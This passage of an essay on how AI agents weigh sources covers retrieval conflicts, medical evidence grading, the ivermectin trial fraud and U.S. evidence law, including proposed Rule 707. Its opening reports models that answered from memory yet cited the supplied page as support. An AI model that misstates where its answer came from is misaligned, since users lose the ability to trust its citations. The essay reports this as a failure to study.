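Models answered from memory more often as the false year became less plausible. For one model, the share of answers from memory rose from 4.6% when the year was wrong by 2 to 5 years to 16.3% when it was wrong by 120 to 200. This fits Hume's principle that a less plausible report deserves less trust. But a model that answers from memory instead of from the page should not then cite the page as support. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, did better in about a quarter of the records, where it gave both the year in the passage and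 the year it remembered, and said the source seemed wrong.

### Weighing memory against a page

It might seem simplest to give an agent a fixed rule, such as always to trust the page. In May 2024 Google's search engine advised users to put glue in pizza sauce, on the strength of a joke in a forum thread. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, use this case to argue that no fixed rule can work everywhere. Their reasoning is easiest to follow if exactly one of the two sources is right whenever they conflict. Let π be the share of conflicts in which the page is right, and score an answer +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The average scores are then

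always trust the page: 2π − 1

always trust memory: 1 − 2π

If π is 0.9, trusting the page scores 0.8 and trusting memory scores −0.8. If π is 0.2, trusting the page scores −0.6 and trusting memory scores 0.6. An agent that knows π can choose the better rule each time. In general, any fixed rule's score is a straight line in π, and the best achievable score is a curve that never falls below those lines.

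A large disagreement between a page and the model's own answer shows that one of them is wrong, but not which, so its size doesn't help an agent decide which to trust either. The existing method AdaCAD gives more weight to the page the more the page changes the model's answer. Pham and Tran tested it on questions for which they had supplied a wrong page. Its average weight on the page was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong.

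They therefore use Bayes' rule. Before answering, their system asks the model six times what it knows, estimates how reliable each remembered fact is, and combines this with a value of π that the user supplies. It can also decline to answer. In a test where a quarter of the pages were intact and the rest were incomplete, wrong or contradictory, its correct answers exceeded its wrong ones by 45.3 percentage points with a Qwen model and 35.0 with a Llama model. The best alternative methods scored 29.4 and 27.5.

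The method depends on the model knowing something useful. On questions about housing law, which the Qwen model mostly got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0 points, while a plain reading of the supplied text scored 11.4. The method also needs a sensible value for π, which an agent on the open web rarely has. Published error rates can provide a rough starting point for some kinds of source, such as medical papers that quote other papers. No such figure exists for an anonymous forum post about pizza, so the agent has to rely on what it knows about forums and glue.

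## How medicine ranks studies and reviews

An agent checking whether a treatment works can use medicine's rankings of evidence. Medical researchers have spent decades ranking kinds of study by how likely they are to mislead, and they usually put syntheses of existing studies at the top. In a systematic review, researchers search for every study that meets stated criteria and assess each one. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results into one estimate.

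One reason for this preference is that pooling trials reduces the effect of chance. In the invented trial, the drug seemed to halve deaths, but the interval ran from 0.24 to 1.06, which includes 1 (no effect). Pooling four such trials with the same result would halve the standard error (the typical size of the random error) and narrow the interval to between 0.34 and 0.73, which excludes 1.

A thorough search also protects against the kind of selective citation that built up the belief about β amyloid in muscle. Reviewers take their figures from a paper's results, so a misleading abstract does less harm.

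### The Oxford levels of evidence

The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine designed its levels as a rule of thumb for doctors who have a few minutes, sometimes in the middle of the night, to find the best available evidence. The current version is a one-page table, Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), in *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence*. Each row is a clinical question. The reader looks for level 1 evidence first and moves on to level 2 only if there is none, and so on down to level 5. These are the top two levels for four of the questions:

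| Question | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How common is the problem? | Local, current survey of a random sample, or a census | Systematic review of surveys that can be matched to local circumstances |
| Is this test accurate? | Systematic review of studies that compare the test with a consistent, blinded standard | One such study |
| What happens without treatment? | Systematic review of studies that follow patients from early in the disease | One such study |
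| Does this treatment help? | Systematic review of randomised trials | One randomised trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect |

The first row reverses the usual order. A dentist in Leeds who wants to know how many local children have tooth decay should prefer last year's survey of Leeds to a review covering forty countries. For common side effects, level 1 includes an experiment on just the patient who is asking, who alternates between the treatment and a substitute. This may be better evidence of whether the pills cause that patient's headaches than a review of thousands of other people.

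Reasoning from how the body works is at level 5 for questions about tests and treatments. It isn't on the list for questions about how common a disease is or how it develops untreated.

The levels are only starting points, and readers can move a study up or down for its quality or the size of its effect. The Oxford Centre gives an example in which the order fails, where a review by a possibly biased organisation leaves out some studies and favours a treatment, while a recent, large and careful trial finds no benefit. More columns could separate good reviews from bad ones, but the table would then be too slow for doctors to use and would still have exceptions. The Centre therefore asks readers to use their judgement.

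### GRADE, step by step

A slower system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), turns much of that judgement into explicit steps. GRADE normally starts from a systematic review, but the Oxford levels still work when nobody has written one, as Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011) point out in *The 2011 Oxford CEBM Evidence Levels of Evidence (Introductory Document)*.

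Reviewers who use GRADE grade all the evidence on one outcome together. The grade expresses how certain they are that the estimated effect is close to the true one. More than 100 organisations use GRADE, including the World Health Organization. The fullest instructions are in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews.

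They begin at "high" for randomised trials and "low" for other studies, because people who receive a treatment outside a trial may differ from those who don't. They then consider five reasons to lower the grade:

| Reason | What reviewers look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how the studies were run | Five of ten trials let patients and carers know who got the treatment |
| Inconsistency | Widely differing results that nobody can explain | Trials disagreed on how much probiotics shorten diarrhoea |
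| Indirectness | People, treatments or outcomes that don't match the question | Most heart patients in the trials also had diabetes, but the question was about all heart patients |
| Imprecision | Few patients or events | The interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and real harm |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable studies never appeared | Fourteen small trials of a haemorrhoid treatment, most with heavy sponsor involvement |

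Each problem usually costs one level and a very serious one costs two. The lowest possible grade is "very low".

Reviewers can also raise the grade, mainly for studies without randomisation, for three reasons. The first is a large effect. Cyclists who wore helmets had about 0.31 times the odds of a head injury, and Schünemann and colleagues suggest a grade of "moderate" because they consider that difference too big for hidden bias to explain easily. The second is that larger doses have larger effects. The painkiller rofecoxib was associated with 1.33 times the usual risk of heart and circulatory problems at low doses and 2.19 times at high doses. The third is that any remaining bias would have hidden the effect. Death rates were higher in American for-profit hospitals than in non-profit ones, although the non-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients.

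The final grade is high, moderate, low or very low, and it can differ between outcomes in the same review. One review of trials on flights longer than six hours found, with high certainty, that compression stockings cut the risk of symptomless blood clots to about a tenth. Certainty was only moderate for clots in surface veins, because the confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.13 times the usual risk. It was low for swelling, because nobody had validated the measurements and the people making them knew who wore stockings. An agent that reports "high-certainty evidence for flight stockings" should therefore name the outcome.

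A study can sometimes show without a comparison group that a procedure causes harm. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes records of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. About 0.85 per 1,000 suffered a perforated bowel within 30 days. Bowels hardly ever perforate by themselves in a given month, and this general principle takes the place of a control group. The records are therefore high-certainty evidence that the procedure caused nearly all of these injuries.

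Certainty also affects what doctors should advise. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) reserve strong recommendations, in general, for evidence of high or moderate certainty.

### What pooling can't remove

GRADE treats bias and imprecision separately because combining studies cures only imprecision. Suppose *k* equally large trials compare a painkiller with no treatment, and patients rate their improvement on a 100-point scale. The drug does nothing. But the patients know who received it, and this adds *b* points to its apparent benefit in every trial. If each trial has a standard error of *s*, the typical error of the pooled result (the root mean square) is

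√(*b*² + *s*² / *k*)

More trials shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. With *b* = 3 and *s* = 6, the results are:

| Trials | Standard error | Average 95% interval | Chance that the interval includes the true effect, zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −8.8 to 14.8 | 92% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 0.1 to 5.9 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.8 to 4.2 | 0.1% |

Someone who reads one trial will probably conclude that the drug's effect is uncertain, while someone who reads the meta-analysis of 100 trials will almost certainly conclude, wrongly, that it works. The biases would have tended to cancel like other random errors if they had differed between trials and pointed in random directions. The calculation also assumes that all the trials took place as reported.

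### Ivermectin and the Egyptian trial

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people hoped that ivermectin, a cheap antiparasitic drug, would treat the disease. Elgazzar and colleagues reported that it cut deaths by more than 90% in an Egyptian trial, one of the largest early ones. They posted the results as a preprint, a paper that no journal had reviewed. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, the trial supplied the largest group of hospital patients in a well-known review by Kory and colleagues and pushed all the review's meta-analyses in the drug's favour. *Ivermectin under scrutiny* reports that some people were hospitalised after taking concentrated ivermectin made for horses.

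The preprint site withdrew the trial in July 2021 after receiving evidence of plagiarism and anomalies in the data. Cruciani explains in *Correction* that his team did not know this when they submitted a review that included the trial the following month. The team had graded the certainty of the evidence as low or very low because most of the studies had a risk of bias. The grading gave readers good reason for caution, but it did not reveal that one trial's data were suspect.

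As soon as the news broke, Andrew Hill, who had led another favourable review, offered to retract it and publish an analysis of what had gone wrong, according to a blog post by journal editor Paul Sax at NEJM (2022). The new analysis, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), separates the trials by quality. In the suspect trial, the risk of death with ivermectin was 0.08 times the risk without it (95% interval 0.02 to 0.35). In trials with a low risk of bias, the ratio was 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66).

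These figures are enough to show how one trial can carry a result. A simple meta-analysis works with the logarithm of each ratio and weights it by 1 / (standard error)². The two intervals imply standard errors of about 0.73 and 0.28. If someone pools just these two results, the suspect trial gets only 12.6% of the weight, but the combined ratio is

exp(0.126 × ln 0.08 + 0.874 × ln 0.96) ≈ 0.70

A 4% reduction in deaths, which could easily be chance, has become a 30% reduction.

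Jack Lawrence and others examined the Egyptian data file and found repeated blocks of patient records, and deaths dated before the trial began. Neither problem would show in a published table of averages. In *The lesson of ivermectin* (2021), Lawrence and colleagues therefore called on reviewers to obtain individual patient data (each participant's record) instead of relying on published summaries.

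Requiring individual data would probably have exposed the Egyptian trial. Lyman and Kuderer (2005), in *The strengths and limitations of meta-analyses based on aggregate data*, agree that individual data are the standard against which to judge other reviews, but report that collecting them can take years and broad international cooperation, which is why most meta-analyses use summaries. *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022) urged readers not to dismiss the usual method yet. A strict rule would also exclude honest trials whose records no longer exist. It seems more practical to require individual data only for trials that could change the conclusion by themselves.

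Later reviews corrected the earlier findings. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* combined 40 randomised trials and found no significant effect on deaths. Without the trials at high risk of bias, the ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.18. That rules out an effect close to the size of the one in the Egyptian trial, though a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

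### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Ivermectin was an unusually public case. The VITALITY study, by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, looked for the same problem across medicine. The team identified 1,330 randomised trials that journals or authors had retracted, and 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of them. They then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews without the retracted trials. The percentages allow for the fact that many of the meta-analyses share a trial or a review:

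| What changed | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

The odds that the direction of a meta-analysis's result would change were 2.6 times as high with 10 studies as with 20 or more.

In 68 of the reviews, at least one conclusion changed substantially. These reviews were used in 157 clinical guidelines or similar documents, though not all of those documents used the affected result. For example, a 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery drew on a review comparing two drugs, droperidol and granisetron. Removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of that comparison, but the guideline didn't use it. The guideline also described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as "well established", but the same review had pooled eight trials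 on whether droperidol causes dizziness, and journals later retracted all eight.

A simple check would have caught many of these trials. Of the 847 reviews, 324 came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted. The other reviews came out before the retractions, so their authors could not have known, but they could have issued corrections later. Few did so, and *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a figure of 5%.

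Xu and colleagues calculate that a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews, but this average covers only the 312 trials that someone had pooled. The other 1,018 do not appear in any of the meta-analyses. The study also does not compare the effect of removing a retracted trial with that of removing an equally large, unretracted one. This comparison would help to interpret the percentages, because removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can change its significance. Removing the retracted trial changed the direction of the effect in 8.0% of meta-analyses when the retraction had nothing to do with the data, and in 8.5% when the data were at fault. Some of the changes therefore probably reflect the fragility of small meta-analyses rather than false results in the retracted trials.

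### Checking whether a trial can be trusted

Retraction comes too late to protect most reviews. In the VITALITY sample, half of the retractions came more than 21 months after publication. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers a way to look for untrustworthy trials themselves. Ordinary bias assessments assess whether a trial's design was sound, and they rarely detect invented data or a mistake that invalidates the analysis.

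Wilkinson and colleagues began with 76 possible checks, surveyed experts about which were useful, and kept 21. Three are about notices published after the trial, such as a retraction. Five are about its conduct, governance and transparency, two about its text and figures, and eleven about its results. A "yes" to any check indicates a possible problem. Reviewers weigh the answers in each group, without calculating a score, and decide whether they have no, some or serious concerns about the trial.

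Reviewers should exclude a trial that raises serious concerns, and run the meta-analysis with and without trials that raise some concerns. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that the tool is not a test for fraud, because honest errors can produce the same signs.

Forty people tried a draft of the tool and took a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that rate, two reviewers working separately, as the instructions recommend, would need about 30 hours in total for a review of 20 trials. Encouragingly, 37 of the 40 testers thought their judgements were reasonable, but this doesn't show how many bad trials the tool catches or how many good ones it wrongly excludes.

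The paper also contains a small example of how second-hand accounts lose qualifiers. It cites VITALITY as finding that removing retracted trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of meta-analyses, but the 16% covers only effects that changed by more than half.

### Objections from philosophers

Even a synthesis of honest trials may not show whether a treatment will work for a particular patient or country. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007) that a good randomised trial can establish that a treatment worked for the people in it, but that whether it will work elsewhere depends on facts the trial doesn't supply. She and Jeremy Hardie later discussed a nutrition programme that gave mothers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu advice and extra food for their children. Malnutrition fell, but a similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. They explained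 that in many Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what.

Ivermectin may be a medical example. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* combined 12 trials with 3,901 patients. The drug's apparent effect on deaths varied with how common strongyloidiasis was in the region. Steroids, a standard treatment for severe COVID-19, can make this parasitic worm infection dangerous, so ivermectin may have saved some patients by killing the worms. The trials recorded few deaths and the regions differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

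GRADE already lowers certainty for indirect evidence. Schünemann and colleagues also say that relative effects tend to be more stable across settings than absolute ones. If a treatment always cuts a risk by a quarter, it lowers an 80% risk to 60% and a 20% risk to 15%, so a doctor can work out the local benefit from the local risk. This helps when patients are more or less ill, but not when the treatment relies on a condition that is missing, such as worms to kill or a mother who controls the food. An agent can treat an "indirect" label as a reason to be careful, but can't learn from it what to look for.

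In *Is Meta-Analysis the Platinum Standard of Evidence?* (2011), Jacob Stegenga objected that reviewers make so many choices about which studies to include and how to weigh them that competent teams can reach different conclusions on the same question. Guyatt and colleagues concede part of this. In their examples, one team rated a study as high risk if one checklist item was high risk, another required two items and a third required three. Guyatt and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever establish the right threshold.

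A less innocent example comes from Kory and colleagues, who reported after the Egyptian trial's withdrawal that leaving it out hardly affected their results. But they had also added data from three other studies and dropped another, and they disclosed neither change in their letter.

The usual answer to Stegenga is that experts who write an ordinary overview make the same choices without stating them. Someone who doubts a meta-analysis can often rerun it, and the VITALITY team reproduced 95.3% of those it tried almost exactly. Rerunning an analysis doesn't show that a choice was correct, but it lets a reader check whether the choice changed the result. If the conclusion is the same under all three thresholds that Guyatt and colleagues describe, the disagreement about which to use doesn't matter.

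Other philosophers think that the rankings undervalue knowledge of mechanisms. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a cause normally takes evidence of how it works as well as evidence that it makes a difference. The case of ivermectin gives their view some support. *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics* argues that favourable early trials of the drug needed closer scrutiny because there were unresolved doubts about whether patients could get enough of it into their bodies for the proposed mechanism to work.

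But reasoning from mechanisms has also misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death after a heart attack, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results appeared in 1991, patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but they also had effects that doctors hadn't accounted for. Mechanisms therefore seem more useful for deciding how hard to check a surprising result than for showing that a treatment works.

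### When to go below the synthesis

An agent asked whether a treatment works in general should start with a recent systematic review and check how certain the evidence is for the outcome the user cares about. It should instead go to the trial itself if the user asks what a particular trial reported, or to a local survey if the user asks how common a disease is in one city.

The agent should check the individual trials when a review reports an effect much larger than similar treatments produce, especially if the effect comes mainly from one study. Reviews usually print each trial's result and interval, so the agent can repeat the weighted average without one trial, as in the ivermectin calculation, and see whether the conclusion holds. If removing a trial changes the conclusion, the agent should search for a retraction or an expression of concern about that trial, because the notice may be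 newer than the review. It should also check any large trial published after the review's search date.

The agent usually can't obtain patient records or have an expert spend 45 minutes on each paper. If a result depends on a trial the agent has reason to doubt, it can still name that trial and report the estimate with and without it.

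## How courts treat originals, hearsay and common knowledge

A judge can stop a jury from hearing some evidence, whereas medicine's rankings only advise doctors which evidence to prefer. American federal courts decide what to exclude under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975 and many states have copied. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Rules of Evidence* contains the text as amended to 1 December 2024. The rules cover all three levels of checking: when a party must produce an original document, when it may rely on someone else's account, and which facts are so well known that nobody has to prove them.

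In an invented example, a laundry sues a hotel for $32,400. The laundry says that it washed 18,000 kilos of linen, that the signed contract set a price of $1.80 per kilo, and that the hotel has paid nothing. The hotel says that the contract price was $1.30 and that it paid the resulting $23,400 in May. The court has to decide what the contract says, how much linen the laundry washed and whether the hotel paid.

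### Originals and copies

Under Rule 1002, a party must produce the original of a writing, recording or photograph to prove what it contains. The hotel's manager therefore can't simply testify that the contract said $1.30. The exact words of a contract matter, people remember them badly, and here a single digit makes a $9,000 difference.

The term "original" is broad. If each side signed its own copy, both copies are originals. An accurate printout of an electronic file is also an original. Rule 1003 also accepts a scan or photocopy, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the copy would be unfair to the other side. If the hotel has grounds to suspect that someone changed a 3 into an 8 before scanning the page, the laundry may have to produce the paper original.

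Rule 1004 lists four situations in which a party doesn't need the original: it is lost or destroyed (unless the party destroyed it in bad faith), no court can compel whoever has it to hand it over, the opponent has it and fails to produce it after fair notice, or the document hardly matters to the case. In any of these situations, the manager could testify from memory. The rule doesn't rank the substitutes, so a party may offer a recollection even if it also has a handwritten copy. Public records would be inconvenient to remove from their offices, so Rule 1005 lets a party offer a certified copy, or one that a witness has compared with the original. The party may use other evidence only if it can't get either with reasonable effort.

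A party needs the original only to prove what a document says. The drafters explain in their official note, published with GovInfo's *Rule 1002. Requirement of the Original*, that a party can prove an event, such as a payment, in other ways even if a written record of it exists. A bookkeeper who handed over a cheque can say so in court without the receipt. But if the bookkeeper knows about the payment only from a bank statement, the hotel needs the statement. The drafters also let a witness testify that they searched a set of records and found no mention of something, so the laundry can call someone to say that its books show no payment. As with any search that found nothing, the value of this testimony depends on how complete the books are.

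The drafters thought courts needed the original less than they once had, because parties can now inspect each other's documents before trial. An AI agent has no power to demand documents, so it has more reason than a modern court to insist on seeing the original when it can.

### Summaries of large records

The figure of 18,000 kilos comes from 1,400 delivery slips. Rule 1006 allows a party to offer a summary, chart or calculation to prove the contents of records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The slips themselves must be admissible, and the laundry must let the hotel examine or copy them.

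Inspection is a useful safeguard because the hotel has a motive to look for mistakes and doesn't have to read everything. If 2% of the slips are wrong and the hotel checks 100 at random, the chance that it finds at least one error is about

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

An agent that relies on someone's total can check a sample of the underlying records in the same way if they are online. Otherwise, it has only that person's word for the total.

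### Hearsay and its exceptions

Under Rule 801, hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Rule 802 excludes hearsay unless another rule or a statute allows it. This can exclude primary sources as well as derivative accounts. A delivery slip is a primary source for the weight of a load, but it is also hearsay if the driver who filled it in doesn't testify. The price in a contract is not hearsay, because signing the contract created the obligation to pay that price.

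The hearsay rule exists mainly because nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker. If the bookkeeper testifies that a bank clerk said the payment had arrived, the laundry can't ask the clerk which account she looked at. Cross-examination can reveal lies, poor memory, ambiguous wording and mistakes of perception, which are much the same weaknesses Schum found in human sources.

Even so, courts admit a lot of hearsay. Rule 803 lists exceptions that apply whether or not the speaker could testify, and Rule 804 lists others for speakers who are unavailable. Most of them depend on a theory about why people in certain circumstances tell the truth:

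| Statement | Why it might be reliable | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| Excited remark about a startling event | The speaker had little time to invent a story | Excitement makes people observe badly |
| Routine business record | The business depends on it and keeps such records regularly | Someone may have written it with a lawsuit in mind |
| Description of symptoms to a doctor | The patient wants the right treatment | The patient may want a particular drug |
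| Statement that damages the absent speaker's own interests | People rarely invent such things | Some people boast of crimes, as Charles IX did |

These theories are open to question. Judge Richard Posner objected in *United States v. Boyce* (2014) that people can make up a lie very quickly, so an immediate statement isn't necessarily honest. The exception for business records has better support, because a laundry that regularly recorded the wrong weights would lose money or customers. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to a train driver's account of a collision, given to the railway two days later, because the railway needed such accounts for lawsuits, not for running trains. Similar caution applies to the police statements made after Hillsborough.

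A statement by the opposing party is admissible even if that party had a motive to lie, because they can come to court and explain it. The hotel can therefore use a text from the laundry's owner saying "thanks, the May money came through". Finally, Rule 807 admits other hearsay if there is enough reason to trust it and it is stronger evidence on the point than anything else the party offering it could get with reasonable effort.

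If one hearsay statement contains another, Rule 805 requires an exception for each. Suppose the hotel's ledger has the entry "bank clerk says payment arrived". The ledger may qualify as a business record, but the clerk doesn't work for the hotel, so her statement needs its own exception. The rule doesn't limit the number of links in the chain. Five links could each satisfy an exception, although under the earlier model of retelling, little certainty might remain after that many.

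### The English alternative

Civil courts in England and Wales have largely given up excluding hearsay. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, a court can't reject evidence merely because it is hearsay. A party should give notice that it intends to use some, and the other side can ask the court for permission to call the original speaker and cross-examine them. The judge then decides how much the statement is worth. The Act tells the judge to consider, among other things:

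- whether the party could reasonably have called the original speaker;
- whether the speaker made the statement at about the time of the events;
- whether it passed through several people;
- whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent something;
- whether it is an edited account, or one made with someone else or for a particular purpose.

An English court would therefore admit the ledger entry, and the judge would probably ask why the hotel hadn't called the clerk or produced a bank statement.

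Weighing hearsay uses more of the available information than excluding it. In the earlier bridge example, the message from the inspector's colleague multiplied the odds that the bridge was unsafe by about 15. A court that excludes the message leaves those odds unchanged. The American rule may still lead to better decisions if the threat of exclusion makes the party bring the inspector, and English civil judges usually sit without a jury, which makes it easier to trust the court with weak evidence. But an agent decides for itself whether to look for the inspector's notes, so excluding the message creates no such incentive. The English approach therefore suits an agent better, and most of the Act's questions apply equally well to a web page.

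### Experts who rely on what others told them

Suppose the laundry calls a consultant, who testifies that 18,000 kilos is plausible for a hotel of this size. The consultant relies on figures that other hotels reported, and nobody from those hotels is in court. Rule 703 allows this if specialists in the field would reasonably rely on such figures. The drafters were thinking of doctors, who make life-and-death decisions using reports from nurses, relatives and technicians. An expert can judge second-hand material better than a juror can, just as the engineer could learn more from the surveyor's report than the house buyer could.

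An expert might merely repeat what someone else found. Rule 703 therefore lets the party that called the expert disclose inadmissible material to the jury only if its value in helping the jury assess the expert's opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice.

The Constitution sets a further limit in criminal cases. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an expert testified about a positive drug test that another analyst had run. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the absent analyst's statements violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such a report without disclosing it, and that most seem to think the expert may not. Judge Furman chairs the committee, which proposes changes to the rules and has postponed any amendment to Rule 703.

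An agent can also restate a laboratory's result in fluent technical language and sound as though it has evaluated the result when it has only passed it on.

### Facts that need no proof

Under Rule 201, a judge can take "judicial notice" of a fact, accepting it without evidence, if nobody could reasonably dispute it. The fact must be generally known in the area the court serves, or be easy to determine from a source whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question. If the bookkeeper claims to have paid at the bank's counter on 4 May 2025, the judge can check a calendar and take notice that the date was a Sunday. The parties have a right to be heard on whether notice is proper. A civil jury must accept a noticed fact, but a criminal jury may reject it.

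A judge can't take judicial notice that a particular bank opens on Sundays just because the judge remembers it. An agent could apply a similar test to what it remembers from training, and state a fact without support only if it is common knowledge or if any good reference work would confirm it.

Courts also rely on far more background knowledge than they formally notice. The drafters point out that when a witness in an accident case says "car", jurors assume without evidence that the witness means an automobile and not a railway carriage. No trial could finish if the parties had to prove every such assumption.

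General knowledge can also contradict a witness. In an Illinois murder trial in 1858, a witness claimed to have seen the crime by the light of a moon high overhead. Abraham Lincoln, for the defense, produced an almanac showing that the moon had been close to setting. The jury acquitted the defendant. The almanac proved that the witness was wrong about the moon's position, but not that it was too dark to see the crime.

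### Testimony that contradicts physical facts

Jurors normally decide whom to believe, but many American courts recognise a physical-facts doctrine, which lets a judge disregard testimony that conflicts with the laws of nature or with undisputed physical evidence. In a typical case, a driver claims to have looked down a straight, clear railway track and seen no train moments before one hit the car.

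Suppose another driver testifies to braking from 60 miles per hour (88 feet per second) and stopping within 40 feet. On a level road, the shortest stopping distance is

*v*² / (2μ*g*)

where *v* is the speed, μ measures the tyres' grip, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared. Even with a grip of 1, which is very good for an ordinary car, the result is 88² / 64.4, or about 120 feet. The testimony can't be right as it stands.

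But the calculation doesn't show which part is wrong. With the same grip, a car travelling at 35 miles per hour could stop in about 41 feet, so the driver may have misjudged the speed and described everything else correctly. Duhem made the same point about failed predictions. Courts therefore generally apply the doctrine only to clear conflicts with undisputed facts. If the conflict depends on someone's estimate of a speed, time or distance, or if the story is merely improbable, they leave the question to the jury.

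Judges can also be too confident that the physical evidence is clear. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a driver who had fled from the police sued an officer for ramming his car and leaving him paralysed. He claimed that he had posed little danger to anyone. The Supreme Court watched a video of the chase and ruled, by eight votes to one, that no reasonable jury could believe him. For *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman showed the video to about 1,350 Americans. Although the video settled how the car moved, viewers disagreed about how dangerous the driving was. Most agreed with the Court, but a substantial minority did not, and opinions varied with people's backgrounds and values.

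### Do the rules express one principle?

In 1744 the English judge Lord Hardwicke said there was only one general rule of evidence, "the best that the nature of the case will admit". Most later scholars thought this principle had shrunk to the rule about original documents. But Dale Nance argued in *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988) that much of evidence law still expresses a duty to offer the best evidence reasonably available. The usual view is that the rules protect jurors from evidence they might overvalue. Nance thought they were aimed more at the parties, who may prefer a convenient second-hand account to a witness who would do badly under questioning.

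Nance's view explains several rules well. A party must produce the original contract unless it burned in a fire. Certified copies of public records take priority over people's memories of them. The test in Rule 807 compares a statement with whatever else the party could reasonably obtain, which is almost Nance's principle word for word.

Rule 803 is harder to explain. The hotel could prove what a bystander shouted after an accident even if the bystander were in the corridor, ready to testify. No general rule makes a party call its best eyewitness or bring a broken machine to court instead of describing it. Edward Imwinkelried's *The Worst Evidence Principle* (1992) offers a rival explanation, that the rules aim chiefly to prevent perjury. A defender of Nance can reply that a remark made on the spot may be better evidence than testimony two years later, and that the opponent can call the bystander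 anyway. That helps explain some of the exceptions, but a court can admit the remark without finding that it is better evidence.

The principle is therefore an incomplete description of American law. It works better as advice to an agent, because an agent following it would look for the best available evidence without assuming that this is always the original.

### Proposed Rule 707

The hearsay rule doesn't clearly cover AI output, because under Rule 801 only a person can make a statement. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin warns that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. An expert who relied on the same output would have to show that it was reliable.

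Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. The current draft applies when a party offers AI output without an expert and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output will help the jury or judge, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. It would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. Ordinarily, the party would need an expert to explain how the system produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

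Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should ask whether the training data suit the population in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, although an expert may overcome this with evidence of a low error rate.

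The rule is not in force. The committee published an earlier version in August 2025, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the rule but decided to consult technology experts before going further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In September a U.S. Courts report (2026) still described the rule as under consideration.

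Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to AI, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to sort good output from bad. Furman's committee doubts that the hearsay rule fits, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A chatbot's answers to follow-up questions may not reveal how it reached its first answer. Validation tests seem a better substitute for cross-examination, since they measure how often the system is wrong.

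The committee is also working on a rule for deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI produced them. Under the draft rule, a party seeking an inquiry into whether a recording is fake would first need evidence that could support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. In a survey this year, only 15 of 931 federal judges reported a deepfake challenge, but the survey couldn't count fakes that nobody noticed.

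An agent could follow the same two steps and treat a record as genuine until it finds a specific reason for doubt. The committee's reporter has suggested possible reasons, such as missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps or the absence of the original file. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the reporter's eight examples concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording.

### What courts have and agents lack

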